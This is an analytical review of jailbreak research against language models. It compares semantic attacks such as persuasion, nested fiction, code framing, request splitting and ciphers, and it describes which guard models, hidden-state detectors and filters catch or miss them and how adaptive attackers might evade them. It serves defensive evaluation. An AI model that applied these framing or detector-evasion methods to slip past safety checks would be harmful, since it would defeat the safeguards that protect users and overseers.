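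A limit on each account is a weaker defence against parallel attacks than against a single conversation, because independent attempts can come from different accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor is better suited to parallel attacks because it links requests across accounts. It adds up the highest suspicion scores among similar requests, so several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review even if none would alone. Each extra attempt then gives the attacker another chance to succeed but also adds to the evidence against the whole series.

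## Semantic attacks: rewording and reframing a request

ReNeLLM's lead over Best-of-N came mainly from its wording, and all semantic attacks rely on the same advantage.

### Why a reframed request gets an answer

Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the success of persuasion and nested stories to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since the prompt pairs the forbidden request with a task the model would normally help with. A model that has learned to refuse questions about making poisons has also learned to help crime novelists and toxicologists, and some prompts resemble both kinds of request. Developers can't solve this by training the model to refuse every mention of poison, because it would then refuse legitimate questions from novelists and toxicologists.

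*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in terms of information. Many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but rearrange the details needed to express it, and the target model puts them back together as it writes its answer. The disguise must therefore hide enough to avoid a refusal but leave enough for the model to infer what the attacker wants.

### Types of semantic attack

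Persuasion attacks give the target model a reason to comply. PAP, the standard example, uses a language model to rewrite a request with techniques that people use on each other, such as logical appeals. The request can stay fairly explicit.

Fictional or professional framing makes a request seem to belong in its setting. DeepInception nests scenes inside one another so that the harmful content appears as part of a story. Professional framing presents the request as part of a job or a training exercise.

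Other attacks present the request as a different task. ReNeLLM rewords the request, then nests it in an everyday task. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming problem. It is a borderline semantic attack because its prompts are readable but look like code rather than prose.

DrAttack splits a request into parts that look less harmful separately and relies on the target model to recombine them. It can do this in a single message, unlike multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over a conversation.

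Encoding and cipher attacks such as CipherChat hide the meaning of a request in text that the target has to decode. That text looks unusual even to a reader who can't decode it. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute these attacks to the gap between what pre-training covers and what safety training covers. Translation into a rarely used language exploits the same gap, but the result is ordinary text to anyone who speaks the language.

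### How well the attacks carry across models

Xu and colleagues ran all five of these attacks except DeepInception in their benchmark, Security Cube, and also ran CipherChat. The success rates below are averages over ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and the token counts come from attacks on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Type | Average ASR | Concentration index | ASR after transfer | Tokens per request |
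|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Another task | 66.6% | 0.12 | 32.3% | 5,700 |
| CodeAttack | Another task, as code | 54.6% | 0.11 | 18.0% | 900 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 48.6% | 0.12 | 35.8% | 13,800 |
| CipherChat | Cipher | 27.4% | 0.16 | 3.7% | 3,900 |
| DrAttack | Splitting | 25.6% | 0.15 | 11.4% | 13,700 |

ReNeLLM had the highest average of the 13 attacks in the benchmark. All four semantic attacks used less than a fifth of PAIR's 74,000 tokens.

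The concentration index shows whether an attack's success is spread across models or comes from a few of them. If a₁ to a_N are the attack's success rates on N models and A is their sum, then

index = (a₁/A)² + (a₂/A)² + … + (a_N/A)²

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack succeeds equally often on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Dividing 1 by the index gives an equivalent number of equally vulnerable models, which is about 8.5 for ReNeLLM and 6.6 for DrAttack. The index doesn't measure how strong an attack is, so an attack that succeeded on 2% of requests to every model would still get 0.1, the best possible score.

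An even spread can also hide important exceptions. ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini, the two most resistant models on average. PAP succeeded on 15% and 10% respectively, and DrAttack on 2.5% for each model. But ReNeLLM's success rate was 0% on Qwen2.5-Max, compared with 61.5% for PAP and 69.5% for CodeAttack. The model's safety training can't easily explain the 0% result, which may reflect a fault in the test. Excluding it, ReNeLLM's average would be about 74%.

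These models are no longer current. ReNeLLM succeeded less often on the newer models that He and colleagues tested, and persuasive rewording succeeded less often on the newer models that Franco tested.

For the transfer test, Xu and colleagues created prompts on four source models and sent them to three others: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Only LLM-Adaptive did better than PAP and ReNeLLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that PAP and ReNeLLM exploit weaknesses that models share, by steering the target towards a task that looks harmless. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. For attacks that don't use the source model's answers, such as PAP and CodeAttack, the result may mainly show how vulnerable the three new targets are.

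They also report a transfer ratio, which is an attack's success rate on the new target divided by its rate on the source model. The average ratio is 0.90 for PAP and 0.43 for ReNeLLM, so PAP loses much less in transfer. A ratio above 1 means that prompts worked better on the new target than on the source, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the source being better defended. DrAttack's average of 2.62 exaggerates this effect. The attack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the sources, so even a modest rate elsewhere produces a huge ratio. Dividing DrAttack's average rate after transfer by its average rate on the four sources gives about 0.44, close to ReNeLLM's figure.

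### What detectors can recognise

Perplexity filters are poorly suited to detecting attacks written as persuasive prose or fiction, because these consist of probable words in a probable order. CodeAttack's prompts resemble ordinary code, which a service used by programmers has to let through. CipherChat's text is easier to flag as unusual.

Guard models assess a prompt's meaning, but they classify these prompts differently. Yin and colleagues give two reasons. A guard model trained on known attacks detects disguises similar to those in its training data but may miss new ones, and broadening its coverage tends to make it refuse harmless requests more often. A general-purpose model used as a guard must infer the user's intent, and a good frame is designed to make it misjudge that intent.

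Detectors can disagree widely about the same prompts. When Xin and colleagues tested ReNeLLM's prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard flagged 89%, OpenAI's moderation filter 42% and GradSafe 3%. Llama Guard and OpenAI's filter had similar false positive rates on the paired harmless prompts, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the gap between them.

Yin and colleagues respond by adding a second check. Their detector summarises a prompt in a structured form, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and checks whether anything important is missing. Requests scattered through code or split into pieces tend to lose content in this process. A fluent persuasive prompt may lose nothing important, so another part of the detector still has to evaluate the original wording.

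Output filters remain useful because a frame usually disguises the request more thoroughly than the answer. In the test above, OpenAI's filter let through 58% of ReNeLLM's prompts, but only 39% of attempts passed when it also checked the answers. However, Xu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges sometimes misclassified harmful content in a fictional context, such as a film, and an output filter could make the same mistake.

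### When the answer drifts from the aim

Each rewrite can change the request in a prompt. The target model may then answer the changed request, or respond to the story around the request and ignore the request itself. In either case, a judge may count the answer as harmful because it is unpleasant, even if it is useless to the attacker.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort answers into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, vague and unhelpful answers, incorrect answers, and real successes. In one of their examples, the request was about physical assault, but the answer discussed assault on the internet. They tested five attacks on four models with 200 harmful requests, and five graduate students judged the answers. PAIR mostly produced refusals, while ReNeLLM mostly produced unhelpful answers.

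This weakens the evidence for ReNeLLM's effectiveness. He and colleagues measured its success rate of nearly 99% using Llama Guard 4, which is built to recognise harmful content, not to check whether an answer would help anyone. Liu and colleagues found that widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimated success rates by an average of 27%. However, their four target models are fairly old and weak, and a stronger model might give fuller answers to the same prompts.

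Translation can take the answer even further from the original request. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into rarely used languages and sent them to three small models. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 96% of the attacks as successful, but one that assessed the content counted 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 answers selected from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated translation as the task.

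### StrongREJECT

In 2024, researchers began to measure this problem systematically. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic and sent to GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They responded with a benchmark of 313 harmful requests in six categories, each with a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. Their judge gives an answer the score

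(1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, on scales from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore earns little even when the model hasn't refused.

Souly and colleagues compared this judge with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Its scores were 0.01 too high on average, while a judge based on GPT-4 overestimated by 0.21 and a search for refusal phrases by 0.48. They then scored 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, two jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 and the rest averaged 0.40 or less. Souly and colleagues name PAIR and PAP as the most effective.

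Low scores could mean that models had refused, so Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments to isolate the jailbreaks' effect on answer quality. They first sent the disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model that would answer them anyway because its developers had removed its safety training. They then applied the same disguises to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. The jailbreaks tested included many encodings, so this trend covers more than semantic attacks.

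Persuasion may be an exception. When Nguyen and colleagues had a different model apply the StrongREJECT criteria, PAP scored highest of eight attacks, with a success rate of 52.7% across their three models. A persuasive prompt can leave the request almost unchanged, so less of its original meaning is lost.

The criteria can miss errors, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard that requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct and sufficiently complete, with any steps in a workable order. JADES, one of the judges compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), divides the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

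### The jailbreak tax

It takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and few evaluators have a version of the model without safety training for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

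tax = (b − j) / b

where b is the accuracy of the original model and j is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. Leaving refusals out of j separates the quality of the answers from the attack's ability to obtain them.

The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of grade-school mathematics problems. PAIR imposed a tax of 91%, reducing accuracy to about 8%. Showing the model many examples of compliant answers reduced accuracy very little, as did overriding the instruction to refuse, so the loss came from particular jailbreaks and not from the refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, and the tax was about as high for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the smaller ones.

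One test of real safety training used mathematics problems reworded to mention bombs or drugs. The rewording made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Because unusual wording might itself make a problem harder, the test included parallel versions about unicorns and potions as a control. PAIR and TAP got answers to over 99% of the problems, and the jailbreaks tested lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

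An attack's yield, the share of questions answered correctly, is its success rate multiplied by the accuracy of the answers. In an invented example, a model has an original accuracy of 90%. Attack A gets past refusals 95% of the time with a tax of 80%, so it yields correct answers to 17% of questions. Attack B succeeds only 40% of the time but has a tax of 5%, so it yields 34%. Comparing success rates alone would wrongly rank A above B.

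PAIR's large tax seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who ranked PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks. The difference probably lies in the tasks. Changing one number in a mathematics problem makes the answer wrong, while a general request for harmful advice can be reworded somewhat without changing what it asks for. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model to preserve the essential content of each question, but that doesn't guarantee that it did. Their biology questions may understate the loss because each had four options. A model that guessed would still get 25% right, so the tax on the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 79.2% without the jailbreak, could hardly exceed 68%.

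### Newer models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

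Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play, injected instructions and adversarial suffixes. The performance loss from ciphers shrank gradually as models became better at decoding them. The loss from role-play and injected instructions fell steeply between Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the next model up, and stayed below 10% in stronger models. Readable disguises thus appear to reduce a capable model's performance only slightly. In both groups, longer jailbreaks caused larger losses, and performance dropped more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall.

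These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that larger models lose just as much from framing. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which leave the question intact, while PAIR and TAP use a language model that may alter it. A stronger target can ignore an irrelevant story or decode a cipher, but it can't recover a detail that the attacker's rewriting has removed. Neither study tested this directly. If this explanation is right, better target models will reduce the loss from framing but not the drift from the original question, and attackers will need better rewriting models to reduce that drift.

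The newer figures also have limits. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, with harmless multiple-choice questions, and reported the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak. That suits estimating what a determined attacker could get, but it may overstate what a casual one would. Most of the jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic biology task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

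## Attack success before and after detectors are added

Four studies ran sets of attacks with and without defences, so their results provide a test of the supposed trade-off between success and stealth. If the trade-off is real, the attacks that succeed most often against an unguarded model should have the largest drop in success rate when a detector is added.

### One guard model against thirteen attacks

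Xu and colleagues tested five defences in Security Cube, running each one alone against 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Two are detectors, Llama Guard and a classifier that reads hidden states (activations). The other three change the system prompt, the model's weights or the finished answer.

They measure a defence by the share of an attack's successes that it removes. If a is the ASR without the defence and d is the ASR with it, then

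relative reduction = (a − d) / a

An attack whose ASR falls from 80% to 20% has a relative reduction of 75%. The table gives the results for eight of the attacks on Mistral 7B. The two "ASR left" columns, which are not in the paper, show each original ASR multiplied by the share of successes that survived, so their values are approximate.

| Attack | ASR, no detector | Reduction, Llama Guard | ASR left | Reduction, hidden-state detector | ASR left |
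|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 91% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 91% | 59.3% | 37% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 96.2% | 3% |
| ActorBreaker | 76% | 21.2% | 60% | 31.8% | 52% |
| CodeAttack | 73% | 95.8% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| PAP | 60% | 33.4% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| MultiJail | 48% | 87.4% | 6% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Best-of-N | 23% | 97.8% | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |

(MultiJail translates requests into other languages.)

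LLM-Adaptive and PAIR fit the trade-off, since the stronger attack is far easier to detect, but ReNeLLM and Best-of-N do not. ReNeLLM is as strong as LLM-Adaptive and keeps about two fifths of its successes, while Best-of-N, the weakest of the 13 attacks on this model, loses nearly all of its own. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between ASR and Llama Guard's relative reduction is about 0.04 on Mistral and −0.09 on Llama 3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. These results give no sign of a relationship, though 13 attacks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

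How an attack produces its wording is a much better predictor of the guard's success. On Mistral, Llama Guard removed at least 87% of the successes of each of the seven attacks that rely on ready-made templates, codes, translations or mechanical changes to the text. It removed at most 59% for each of the six attacks in which a language model writes much of the prompt anew. The same division holds on Llama 3, except for CipherChat, which lost only 22%. Attacks in the same category can fall on different sides of this division. CodeAttack and PAP are both semantic, but CodeAttack puts every request into one of a few fixed programming formats, while PAP composes a new argument each time.

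Some of the figures are doubtful. In a separate test of older and newer models, Xu and colleagues list different success rates for Mistral on the same benchmark, with 46% for Best-of-N, 96% for PAIR and 80% for PAP. With these rates, success after Llama Guard would be about 1%, 72% and 53%, so the order would not change. On Llama 3, Llama Guard's reduction is exactly 0% for both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which is odd because on Mistral it removed a quarter of PAIR's successes and a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's.

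It is also unclear whether the attacks could revise their prompts in response to a defence. Xu and colleagues' diagram of the benchmark shows the attacker doing so, but they describe the experiments as sending a finished prompt to the model with or without a defence. If PAIR could keep revising after a block, some of its remaining 60% success rate came after Llama Guard had already flagged an earlier prompt, and its undetected success rate would be lower.

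### A different detector, a different order

PAIR tied for the highest success rate after Llama Guard was added, but the hidden-state detector eliminated nearly all of its successes. On both target models, this detector removed at least 96% of the successes of 11 of the 13 attacks, all except ActorBreaker and MultiJail. (The paper's text gives the count as nine out of eleven, but its table lists 13 attacks.) MultiJail did far better against this detector than against Llama Guard, so how well an attack evades detection can depend heavily on the detector.

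Xu and colleagues attribute the detector's success to a clear separation in one of the model's later layers, where harmless prompts formed a tight cluster and successful jailbreaks from every attack lay in a different region. They do not explain the two exceptions. ActorBreaker spreads its request over a conversation whose messages may each look harmless, and a classifier trained mainly on English prompts might not detect the same content in another language. In either case, the attack could fall outside the region that the classifier associates with jailbreaks.

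Unlike the probes that Anthropic uses, this detector takes its hidden states from an additional model with seven billion parameters, so it works without access to the target model's internals but needs more compute than a probe. It added 3.2 seconds per request, compared with 0.8 seconds for Llama Guard, but used less than half as much memory.

A reduction of 100% is also less impressive without a false positive rate, which Xu and colleagues do not report for either detector. They checked that the defended model could still answer questions on logic, arithmetic, calculus and similar subjects, and found little or no loss, but few detectors would mistake such questions for attacks. Harmless questions about poisons or explosives would be a harder test, and a detector that blocked all of them would still have passed their check.

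### Filtering both prompts and answers

Xin and colleagues come closer to testing stealth at a known false positive rate, because they ran the same filters on their 417 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They applied ten attacks to the harmful prompts, then ran six detectors on both the attack prompts and the target's answers, except for GradSafe, which works only on prompts. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the attacks succeeded. The following results are for six of the attacks on Mistral 7B. They call LLM-Adaptive "Adaptive".

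| Attack | ASR, no filter | Average pass rate, six detectors | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Possible undetected success, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 99% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 18% | 8% | 6–8% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 22% | 13% | 11–13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 15% | 9% | 3–9% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 31% | 26% | 0–26% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 31% | 20% | 0–20% |

The second and third columns look like good evidence for the trade-off. LLM-Adaptive has the highest ASR and the lowest pass rate, while the two weakest attacks pass most often. Xin and colleagues conclude that some advanced attacks evade detection but succeed less often.

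However, the pass rate also counts requests that the target refused. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so an output filter should not flag it. Weak attacks produce more refusals and can therefore have higher pass rates even if their successful attempts are no stealthier. Multiplying DrAttack's ASR of 67% by its average pass rate of 31% gives 21%, which would be its undetected success rate only if successful and unsuccessful attempts were equally likely to pass.

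The two figures still set limits. If s is the share of attempts that succeed and p the share that pass, the share that do both is at least s + p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and p. These limits give the last column of the table. They are narrow for strong attacks, which produce few refusals, and wide for weak ones. AutoDAN got undetected harmful answers to at least 11% of requests, whereas DrAttack's figure could be anywhere from zero to 26%. DrAttack may therefore be the most dangerous attack in the table or one of the least. (The limits treat each attack as a single finished prompt. An iterative attack may have triggered the detector earlier in its search.)

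Only successful attempts should be compared, and Xin and colleagues chart these separately for Mistral. They also report that successful attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to be stealthier than those on other models, citing higher pass rates. The pass rates in their tables support this only weakly, because both Llama models refused more often. With PAIR, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 78% of Mistral's answers but 2% of Llama 2's, as expected if most of Llama 2's answers were refusals.

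Averaging over six detectors also distorts the results. GradSafe flagged only 9% of DrAttack's prompts, which accounts for about half of that attack's average pass rate. PromptGuard flags everything, so it lowers the average pass rate of every attack. With Llama Guard alone, which had a false positive rate of 6%, LLM-Adaptive is still the easiest attack to detect, but PAIR and TAP are not much harder.

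### Why varied prompts are harder to detect

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why some attacks survive detection and LLM-Adaptive does not. Many attacks start from an existing jailbreak prompt (a seed) and change it until it works. The resulting prompts resemble each other and look unlike ordinary messages, so a detector that has learned one can recognise the rest. An attack that composes a new prompt for each request leaves a detector fewer shared patterns to match.

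Seventeen attacks were tested on nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories of forbidden use, and 16 of the attacks were then tested against eight defences. One defence only adds a safety reminder to the prompt, while the other seven screen text. The success rates below are averages over the models on which each attack could run. AutoDAN, GCG and COLD need a model's internal values, so they have results for only five of the nine models. COLD is a white-box attack designed to produce fluent prompts.

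| Attack | Starts from a seed | No defence | PromptGuard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Yes | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| COLD | No | 45% | 39% | 25% | 17% |

The most surprising result is that PromptGuard stopped all of AutoDAN's prompts, which pass a perplexity filter because they are readable. Reused wording can still expose a readable attack to another kind of detector. The perplexity filter also did not reduce LLM-Adaptive's success rate, despite the attack's garbled suffix, probably because the suffix is a small part of a long and otherwise readable prompt.

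Seeds explain only part of the drop in attack success. GCG starts without one, yet its success still fell to 2% under all eight defences. A perplexity filter alone cut it from 57% to 9% because GCG's text is so unusual. COLD, another white-box attack without a seed, kept a 17% success rate. A prompt can therefore be easy to detect because it resembles known attacks or because it is unlike anything people normally write. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack avoid both problems. Chu and colleagues did not vary diversity within a single attack, so their explanation rests on comparisons between attacks that also differ in other ways.

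Updates to a model can also weaken attacks that reuse the same wording. Chu and colleagues repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. Most attacks became less effective when OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version in February. The hand-written prompts largely stopped working, while PAIR and TAP remained fairly stable.

The test questions may make the attacks that got past the detectors look more dangerous than they are. When the 160 questions were sent without any attack, the answers counted as successes 42% of the time. The rate was 3% for illegal activities but 86% for political campaigning and 94% for requests that conceal the use of AI. A guard model built to catch violence or weapons is unlikely to flag a request for campaign material. Some of DrAttack's 36% success rate after detectors were added could therefore come from mild requests that most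 models answer anyway. The effect on the ranking of attacks should be smaller, since every attack used the same questions.

These results, like Security Cube's, show almost no connection between an attack's success and its detectability. Across the 16 attacks, the rank correlation between the undefended ASR and the relative reduction from all eight defences is about 0.1. The defences reduced the ASR to zero for LLM-Adaptive, which had the highest undefended ASR, but also for two hand-written prompts with an undefended ASR of 43%.

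### Several detectors at once

Combining detectors can help if they miss different attacks. Luo and Han measured this with five attacks chosen from 19 for their strength against unguarded models: LLM-Adaptive, ReNeLLM, a gradient-based attack called DSN, and two that use fixed templates. They first tested single defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then combined the best.

Llama Guard 3 reduced attack success by 67% on average when it checked answers alongside their prompts. WildGuard, a guard model of similar size, reduced it by 71%. If they missed attacks independently, using both would reduce success by roughly 90%, but the measured reduction was 84%, so they tend to miss some of the same attacks. Adding two more guard models raised the reduction only to 88%. Combining detectors placed at different stages worked better.

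| Combination | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added parameters | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |
| Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.5 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.2 seconds |

(The pair of input guards in the first row is not the pair used in the other two.)

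Luo and Han measured the change in answer quality on three other models by having a language model compare their answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. Quality falls partly because detectors block harmless requests. Using more detectors does not always lower quality further, because a well-chosen pair can block fewer harmless requests than one poorly suited filter. The perplexity filter alone reduced quality by 8.9% while reducing attack success by only 19%.

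They then tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 HarmBench requests. The largest combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT and 96% on Gemini, and the pair of input guards reduced it by 90% and 85%. They also measured false positives with XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of these prompts. The pair of input guards rejected 1.2%, or three prompts, which makes it attractive for a service with few attackers.

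The test behind these reductions was strict on the detectors, because a single success within a budget of up to 80 calls counted even if the detectors blocked every other attempt. But it also favoured them, since all five attacks work in a single message and none resembles ActorBreaker, which did best against the detectors in Security Cube. Luo and Han also report the combined results only as averages, which can hide a single attack that gets through.

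### Agreement and conflict between the studies

Three studies report results for LLM-Adaptive separately, and all three find that a good detector stops nearly all of its attacks. This is the most consistent result, and it holds across several detectors, judges and sets of requests.

Estimates of how much Llama Guard reduces PAIR's success vary widely. In Xu and colleagues' test, it removed about 25% of PAIR's successes on Mistral. In Chu and colleagues' results, the original Llama Guard removed 28%, the second version 42% and the third 48%. Xin and colleagues' figures imply a reduction of at least 90% on Mistral. They used the third version and checked answers as well as prompts, which explains part of the gap. PAIR's prompts also change between runs, and the questions it disguises may change too.

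Results for PromptGuard conflict even more sharply. Xin and colleagues found that it flagged at least 99% of PAIR's prompts on all seven target models, while Chu and colleagues found that it lowered PAIR's average ASR only from 64% to 56%. PromptGuard gives each prompt separate scores for being harmless, a jailbreak or an injection (an instruction inserted from outside). Xin and colleagues added the jailbreak and injection scores, and their detector also flagged every harmless prompt. Chu and colleagues' result is more believable because their detector stopped every seeded attack but few of PAIR's prompts, so it was at least distinguishing between them. However, they report no false positive rate, so it is unclear how often their version would flag ordinary users' harmless prompts.

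Results also conflict for conversations that escalate. Llama Guard flagged at least 95% of Crescendo attacks on the two GPT-4 models in Xin and colleagues' test, but it removed only 21% of ActorBreaker's successes on Mistral. Xin and colleagues suggest that the finished conversation remains recognisable as harmful even though it built up slowly. That would help a detector that checks the whole exchange at the end, but detection might then come too late to stop an answer. The two attacks also approach the forbidden subject differently, so one result does not refute the other.

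(Some entries in Xin and colleagues' table for commercial models cannot be right. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 92% of prompts, yet 21% of attempts supposedly passed both checks. The Mistral figures used above are consistent with each other.)

### The age of the target models

Most of the evidence comes from models that few people would now choose to deploy. Mistral 7B, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 date from 2023, and the newest model in Chu and colleagues' comparison is DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024. Only Luo and Han include models from 2026, and both models are small. They left out the strongest commercial models partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs, which leaves little attack success for a detector to reduce.

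If an attack writes much the same prompt for every target, using an old target model is less of a problem for measuring detection than for measuring success. Xin and colleagues found that DrAttack's ASR ranged from 9% on Llama 3.1 8B to 67% on Mistral, but Llama Guard flagged between 58% and 66% of the attack's prompts on all seven targets. A service could therefore get a reasonable estimate of that detection rate from an old model, though it would learn very little from the ASR.

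Iterative attacks are different because they revise their prompts using the target's answers. Llama Guard flagged 87% of PAIR's prompts for Mistral, 62% for GPT-4 Turbo and 38% for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a more capable model can understand a subtler request, so the search can end with a prompt that a guard model is less likely to flag. If that is the cause, guard models will recognise iterative attacks on new models less easily than tests on old models suggest. Two commercial models are too few to establish a trend, and the faults in that table are another reason for caution.

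### Attackers who respond to the detector

The main objection to all of these results is that none of the four studies developed an attack against a particular detector. A determined attacker would find out what the detector blocks and change the attack accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whom Luo and Han cite, found that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass defences against jailbreaks. A 99% reduction measured with a published prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how well the detector would block a new one.

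Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed some attacks that target specific defences, because they chose attacks by their success against undefended models. Xu and colleagues say that researchers still need to test hidden-state detectors against attackers who take the hidden states into account. Attackers who adapt to a detector could also change the ranking of attacks, as happened with the bigram filter. LLM-Adaptive's poor stealth in these studies may come from its published template rather than from the search behind it.

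Defenders can adapt too, so a test that keeps the detector fixed while the attacker improves is as artificial as one that keeps the attack fixed. Providers can retrain a guard model on new attacks, as Anthropic does. The declining success of hand-written prompts on GPT-3.5 suggests that updating the target model can have a similar effect. Providers can also combine detectors that rely on different evidence, so a change that helps an attack evade one may not help it evade another.

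Xu and colleagues tested each detector separately, but Security Cube's figures indicate how much combining them might help. If Llama Guard and the hidden-state detector both screened the same fixed attacks on Mistral, they would block at least as many successful attacks as the better of the two does alone, leaving a success rate of no more than about 6% for any attack except ActorBreaker. PAIR, PAP and MultiJail each do well against one detector and badly against the other. ActorBreaker does well against both, and would still succeed on between 36% and 52% of requests, depending on how many of the same attacks both detectors catch. Combining detectors would therefore work well against most of these attacks but poorly against long conversations, unless one of the detectors can follow the whole exchange.

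Each added detector can also block more harmless requests, and retraining only helps after the provider has noticed the new attack. An attacker who can download the detector may notice its weaknesses first. Llama Guard, PromptGuard and WildGuard are all openly available, so their providers cannot see who is studying them. With a private detector, the attacker has to learn from the service's responses, and each attempt adds to the account's history. Results from fixed attacks are much more useful for predicting what will happen when people reuse published methods than for predicting what a well-resourced attacker can do after studying the detector.

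## Why published success rates are hard to compare

Two papers from 2026 each tested Best-of-N on 200 requests from HarmBench. Its average success rate was 18% according to Xu and colleagues and 81% according to He and colleagues. Best-of-N ranks last of 13 attacks in Security Cube but beats both PAIR and TAP in Fair-ASR.

### Two averages for one attack

The two tests have little in common except their requests. He et al. also ran a later test with fewer calls and a different judge, in which Best-of-N averaged 18.0%, so their paper contains both a high and a low figure.

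| Feature | Security Cube | Fair-ASR, main test | Fair-ASR, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 18.1% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| Requests | HarmBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
| Target models | Ten, from GPT-3.5 to Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, GPT-4o | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Calls per request | Not stated | Up to 100 | Up to 20 |
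| Judge | GPT-4o and Llama Guard, with people settling disagreements | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o, top score only |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of tries allowed is probably a large part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues say that they kept each attack's original settings, and the original Best-of-N study allowed 10,000 tries, but they almost certainly used fewer. On Llama 3 8B, the attack failed on 89% of requests and should have used every allowed try on each of them. It averaged only about 29,000 tokens per request, so 10,000 tries would leave about three tokens per try for the prompt and answer combined. The actual limit may have been anywhere from a few dozen to a few hundred tries.

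Differences between the target models are also unlikely to explain all of the variation in success rates. Even for the most closely matched models, Best-of-N succeeded on 11% of requests in Security Cube (Llama 3 8B) and 96% in Fair-ASR (Llama 3.1 8B), and neighbouring versions of a model rarely differ that much.

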